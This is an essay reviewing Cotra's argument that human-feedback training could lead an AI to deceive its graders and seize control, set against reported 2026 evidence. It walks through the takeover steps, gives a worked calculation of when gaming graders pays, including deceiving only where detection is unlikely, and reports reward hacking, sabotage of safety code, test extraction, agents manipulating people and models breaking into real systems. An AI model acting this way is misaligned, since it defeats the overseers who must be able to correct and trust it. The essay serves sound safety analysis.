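Planning a wedding is a much worse training task. It takes months, depends on what other people do, and has no correct answer to check against. A company can't run the same wedding 10,000 times to learn which caterer to call first. This is close to the student's objection about long projects with few rewards. Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, but warned that tasks whose answers are hard to verify may not have had the same speedup.

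Checkability doesn't explain everything, though. Slay the Spire 2 is a card game with clear wins and losses, and Cotra's harder gaming task was to match a top player with 50 hours of practice. In one project, agents won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one. Her rules barred developers from training the model on the game beforehand, so it had to learn as it played. A researcher in a new field also has to learn while working, and training on many checkable tasks may not be enough to teach a model that skill.

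### Cost, tasks and optimisation

Cost has so far mattered least of the three ways Cotra thought HFDT might fail. Wiblin puts the industry's capital spending for 2026 at around $600 billion, and revenue has grown fast enough to keep investors interested. Current models do research-level mathematics on budgets that companies are willing to fund, though full automation could still require a model that nobody can afford.

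A shortage of suitable tasks is now the most serious of the three. Developers can produce huge numbers of automatically checked coding and mathematics problems, but long, open-ended projects are much harder to produce and grade. METR needs tasks only for testing, which takes far fewer than training would, yet its March suite of about 230 had none longer than 30 hours. The best reason for optimism is that models are also getting better at work that is hard to check, which suggests that some skills carry over from the tasks that companies can grade.

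The worry about optimisation is weaker than it was in 2022. Gradient descent has found models that can settle open problems, and the known plateaus move when researchers change the model or the training. Research judgment may still be much harder to learn this way than proof or code.

Large parts of the premise are still untested. No public result shows an AI running the whole research loop for months, from choosing a worthwhile question to recognising that the answer is wrong. It also hasn't been shown that the same strategy would keep improving such a system after it passed the best human researchers. Human graders would then be judging work better than their own, and there may be no answer key to use instead.

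## How the assumption leads to takeover, and what later evidence shows

In Cotra's takeover argument, the danger also begins with graders who can't properly judge the work. She assumes that HFDT has produced Alex and asks how such a model would behave. Her reasoning has six steps.

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Alex plans well in almost any field | HFDT scales far |
| Alex understands how Magma trains and grades it | HFDT scales far |
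| Deceiving graders sometimes earns more than honesty | Fallible human feedback |
| Training favours a policy of deceiving them when it pays | Fallible human feedback, naive safety effort |
| Humans lose track of what the released copies are doing | HFDT scales far, racing forward |
| Seizing control pays better than pleasing humans | All three premises |

Planning ability follows from the assumption almost by definition, since nobody can do frontier research without it. Situational awareness, a model's understanding of what it is and who controls its rewards, follows nearly as directly. Magma wants Alex to do machine-learning research, so Alex has to understand how people train models like itself, and the feedback it gets contains many clues about what graders notice and miss. Cotra compares Alex to a law firm associate who knows that drinking at after-work happy hours affects who makes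 partner.

Graders also have mistaken beliefs. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have received more reward by hiding what it knew about the solar system, and Cotra thinks Magma's engineers must have blind spots too. Most opportunities to exploit graders' errors are more mundane. For example, Alex might make a supply chain more efficient from day to day but fragile in a rare shortage, and graders would notice only the efficiency.

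Training therefore pushes Alex towards playing the training game, in which it knowingly disregards what its graders want whenever doing so gets more reward. Magma can hire more thoughtful graders, ask Alex to explain itself, or set up temptations and penalise Alex for giving in. Cotra expects such measures to remove nearly all the bad behaviour that people can recognise and test for. But Alex would still have reason to play the training game, because thoughtful graders have weaknesses too. Honesty can at best get as much reward as gaming, and only if Magma removes every situation in which Alex could see that dishonesty would get more.

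Cotra doesn't consider this catastrophic in itself, since employees and advertisers do it all the time. The danger comes after release, when copies of Alex do research so fast that Magma's staff can follow it no better than someone from 1700 could follow a sped-up film of the next three centuries. The staff can only reward crude signs of success, such as rising profits. If Alex wants reward, controlling the data centre would let it give itself the maximum for ever, which humans would never do. If it wants something else, it is still better off if nobody can retrain it. Alex might sincerely want to help people, but that wish would have survived training only if Alex had lied whenever lying earned more reward, so its behaviour in the laboratory would look the same as it would with any other goal.

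The last step is the most speculative. It requires both that the copies could defeat humanity, which is the stronger version of the capability premise, and that Alex has goals extending well beyond the task at hand.

### What a grader's mistakes are worth

The argument works even if grading errors are rare, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Magma runs 1,000 training episodes. In 980 of them, the graders judge correctly, and an honest policy and a gaming policy both earn a reward of 0.9. In the other 20, the graders make a mistake, so the honest policy earns 0.4, while the gaming policy earns 1.0 by telling them what they want to hear.

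honest average = (980 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.4) ÷ 1,000 = 0.890

gaming average = (980 × 0.9 + 20 × 1.0) ÷ 1,000 = 0.902

Even this small difference can matter, because training doesn't have to use the overall average. DeepSeek's method, for instance, compares only attempts at the same problem. If 4 of 16 attempts at one of the 20 badly graded episodes game the grader, training reinforces those 4 as strongly as the 4 correct answers in the earlier mathematics example.

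Now suppose Magma gives a reward of −5 whenever it catches gaming. If the chance of detection is p, gaming one of the 20 episodes earns on average

(1 − p) × 1.0 + p × (−5) = 1 − 6p

This equals honesty's 0.4 when p is 10%. Once Magma catches a tenth of the gaming, gaming no longer pays.

Cotra replies, in the appendices to *Without specific countermeasures*, that a capable model would choose when to game, holding back where humans might plausibly find out later and going ahead where they probably wouldn't. Suppose the chance of detection is 30% in 15 of the 20 episodes and 2% in the other 5. The average is 23%, more than twice the break-even rate, so a model that games all 20 does far worse than an honest one. But a model that games only the 5 low-risk episodes earns 10.4 across all 20, compared with 8 for an honest model.

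Selective dishonesty only works if the model can tell which episodes are safe to be dishonest in. A weaker model would misjudge them and be penalized, so the same training could make a weak model honest while teaching a stronger one to be dishonest only when it judges that to be safe.

The example also assumes that gaming increases reward in only 2% of episodes. In a LessWrong comment, Cotra estimated that in basically every complex episode a model could do a little better by thinking about the reward and being slightly less than forthright. She had no measurements, but her argument convinced the commenter she was answering, who had expected such cases to be very rare.

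### Objections from the 2022 thread

Reward strengthens whatever computation came before it, and Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, saw no reason for that to produce a model that values reward itself. He pointed out that some neuroscientists know that stimulating the brain directly produces more reward, but don't stimulate their own brains.

Cotra answered that her claim was about behaviour. She was agnostic about whether Alex would value reward or "some other complicated mix of things". Models with many different motives could play the training game, and training selects for the ones that do.

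That answer works well for the laboratory, but less well for what happens afterwards. Once Alex faces a situation it never met in training, its motives matter a great deal, and Cotra has to rely on the claim that almost any motive favours escaping human control. A model with modest or short-lived aims might not try to escape. Turner's comparison came up again in a 2026 discussion of *Anthropic has some alignment problems*. One contributor noted that people stubbornly treat direct brain stimulation as unrewarding, even though it is rewarding, and asked how well human feedback gives models a similar aversion and what stops other training from breaking it down.

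Peter McCluskey doubted that Alex would look far enough ahead. He thought a company in a hurry would favour quick training, so he expected Alex to be more short-sighted than the people running Magma. Cotra replied that Magma could give a provisional reward at once and edit it later, as the consequences became clear. This wouldn't slow training, and it would make Alex a better long-range planner, but it would also teach Alex to care about what people will think months from now. Carl Shulman had already pointed out in the same thread that a model trained on edited rewards has an interest in who will do the editing. Even a model with short tasks might then have a reason to think about takeovers.

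McCluskey's objection has held up fairly well. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, estimated in June 2026 that reinforcement learning episodes last a week at most. He therefore expected models to learn to grab short-term reward, without the ambitious long-range goals that a takeover requires. Cotra's reply depends on companies revising rewards long after the event, but in the recipes that DeepSeek and Moonshot published, programs compute most rewards immediately.

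Ivan Vendrov objected that gradient descent changes a model in small steps, so if abilities also grow gradually, a skilled deceiver has to develop out of a clumsy one. Graders would catch the clumsy one, and training would instil honest habits before deception could work. He added that he certainly wouldn't bet humanity's future on this. Adam Jermyn replied that an ability can grow continuously and still rise very steeply, especially in a model with memory, which does much of its learning outside gradient descent. Another commenter described how Alex could become a skilled deceiver without a sudden jump. Alex could consider deceiving its graders, correctly conclude that it isn't good enough yet, and stay honest until it is, so there would be no clumsy deception for training to punish.

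Cotra considered a version of this idea in her appendices. She doubted that early lessons would last if Alex was steadily rewarded for breaking them. She also thought Alex might start pursuing reward almost immediately, because it would have read a great deal about reinforcement learning before that stage of its training began.

### Cheating in training and testing

There has been a clumsy phase, and companies have caught a lot of "reward hacking", where models earn reward in ways the designers didn't intend. So far, catching it hasn't produced reliably honest models.

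Anthropic's most informative experiment is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues, November 2025). The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Claude's training that they knew were vulnerable to such cheating. One trick was to exit a program early with a code that the grader counted as success. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

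Ordinary training with human feedback then made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks. This is close to what Cotra predicted for everyday safety measures. More encouragingly, when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. How a model generalises from cheating seems to depend partly on how the context frames the cheating, a factor that Cotra's argument from incentives leaves out.

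Later models also show signs of adapting to whoever is grading them. A researcher commenting on the LessWrong post *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* reports that "exploitative grader awareness" increased over training in recent Anthropic models such as Mythos Preview. MINT Research's *Frontier Model Risks and Assurance* (2026) summarises an essay by the blogger nostalgebraist, who observed that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to extract hidden tests or source code during METR's evaluations but didn't look for answer keys in ordinary software work. Nostalgebraist suggests that the sense of being in a graded episode triggers the behaviour.

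If so, cheating may stay confined to tests. That would be good for people who use the models, but less so for people who rely on the tests. It wouldn't rule out Cotra's scenario, because Magma keeps grading Alex after release.

### Do checkable rewards help?

Cotra's third step is about human error, but companies now train models largely on rewards that a computer can check. Political opinions and charm don't affect a proof checker's results, so on a mathematics problem with a formal proof, the number of bad episodes in the example might fall from 20 to almost none.

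Software tests, however, check only what a programmer thought to write down, which may be much less than what the programmer wanted. The early-exit trick in Anthropic's experiment passed an automatic check without fooling any human. In such cases the model still has an incentive to exploit its grader, but through flaws in the grader's code rather than in human psychology. Cotra already thought fully automated rewards were worse than human feedback, so she has little reason to find this shift reassuring.

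Much of the remaining work still needs a judge, and a model trained to judge can favor irrelevant features. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes how OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures. ChatGPT learned to mention them, OpenAI used some of those answers to train further models, and several versions kept bringing up goblins. The result was harmless and easy to spot, but no one at OpenAI had meant to reward it.

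Checkable rewards weaken one part of the argument. A model that trains mostly on proofs and code gets less practice at manipulating people, and engineers can fix a faulty test more easily than a human's faulty judgment. But a model that learns to defeat automatic graders gets practice at getting around computer security, which would also be useful in a takeover.

### From cheating to seeking control

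Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents from 2026 in which Claude models, outside the training environment, broke into other people's real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents.

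Other agents were less open. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving their tasks. They made some edits from an account with an administrator's name, except that one letter was replaced by an identical-looking Cyrillic one. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents invented human identities and used them to manipulate people. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, investigated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in which OpenAI agents cooperated on a large scale to cheat in a security test.

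Models understand a good deal about how people grade them, and some knowingly go against their developers' wishes to score better. This is strong evidence for the middle of Cotra's argument, but much weaker evidence for its final step, takeover. In the cases Anthropic assessed, the models were trying to finish their task, and breaking into a system to do that is different from wanting lasting control over one's own rewards. The two could be hard to tell apart in a more capable model, since both would involve acquiring access and avoiding interference.

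Cotra expected this ambiguity. If researchers train out one bad behaviour after another and eventually find no more, the models may have become safe, or they may have learned to recognise the tests. She thought both sides might cite the same observations for years.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* interprets model behaviour in a way that supports Cotra. It reports that on difficult tasks, models try to appear to have performed well, possibly at the expense of other aims. It calls this "apparent-success-seeking", which is close to playing the training game. However, it describes the idea as speculative and predicts much less of this behaviour in typical programming work.

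Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports a more hopeful trend. By several measures, including how well models follow their developers' written specifications, more capable models have also been better aligned. Cotra's argument suggests that the danger grows with capability, so this trend counts against it to some degree. But she would also expect this trend if models had become good at passing tests, and *Four fake graphs* judges the improvement too small for the rising stakes. Moody rejects the word "rogue" altogether as a misleading anthropomorphism. That is a fair complaint about headlines, but Cotra's central claim is about which behaviour earns reward and doesn't require models to be rebellious.

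Nobody has yet tested the case that matters most to the argument, in which models are far more capable than their overseers. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, told Transformer (*No, alignment isn't solved*) that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because current models aren't really superhuman.

In October 2026, METR reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is right, the risk is low mainly because HFDT hasn't scaled far enough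 yet.

### The slowdown of 2026

Cotra's other two premises concern companies' behaviour, which changed in the summer. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company temporarily slowed its scaling, including by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks. It cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes a journalist's report that a larger training run also remained on hold, and that chief executive Sam Altman attributed the slowdown to "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models.

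Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that only days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had insisted its safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down. By early September, Anthropic had also paused its riskiest reinforcement learning, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). In a post that autumn, Cotra noted that both companies had reported slowing this kind of training to improve safety.

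Read literally, "naive safety effort" no longer describes these two companies. They are responding to misalignment itself, and some of their measures require substantial resources. TechSpot reports an estimate that OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. But METR's review suggests that these efforts may still be inadequate.

The "racing forward" assumption has held up better, since a two-week pause shows that companies can stop but not that they would stop for long. OpenAI has since released a version of Astra. In November, two months after Anthropic's pause, Cotra judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI had already sped up Anthropic's progress enough to cross the company's own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

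Competition makes longer pauses difficult. According to Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes that no laboratory can responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. Yet The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Cotra had this pressure in mind when she warned that what matters is the safety effort of the least cautious companies if they race ahead.

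Pachocki has also proposed that companies agree on common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but pointed out that this measure doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining alone would give companies a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which is the training Cotra's argument is about.
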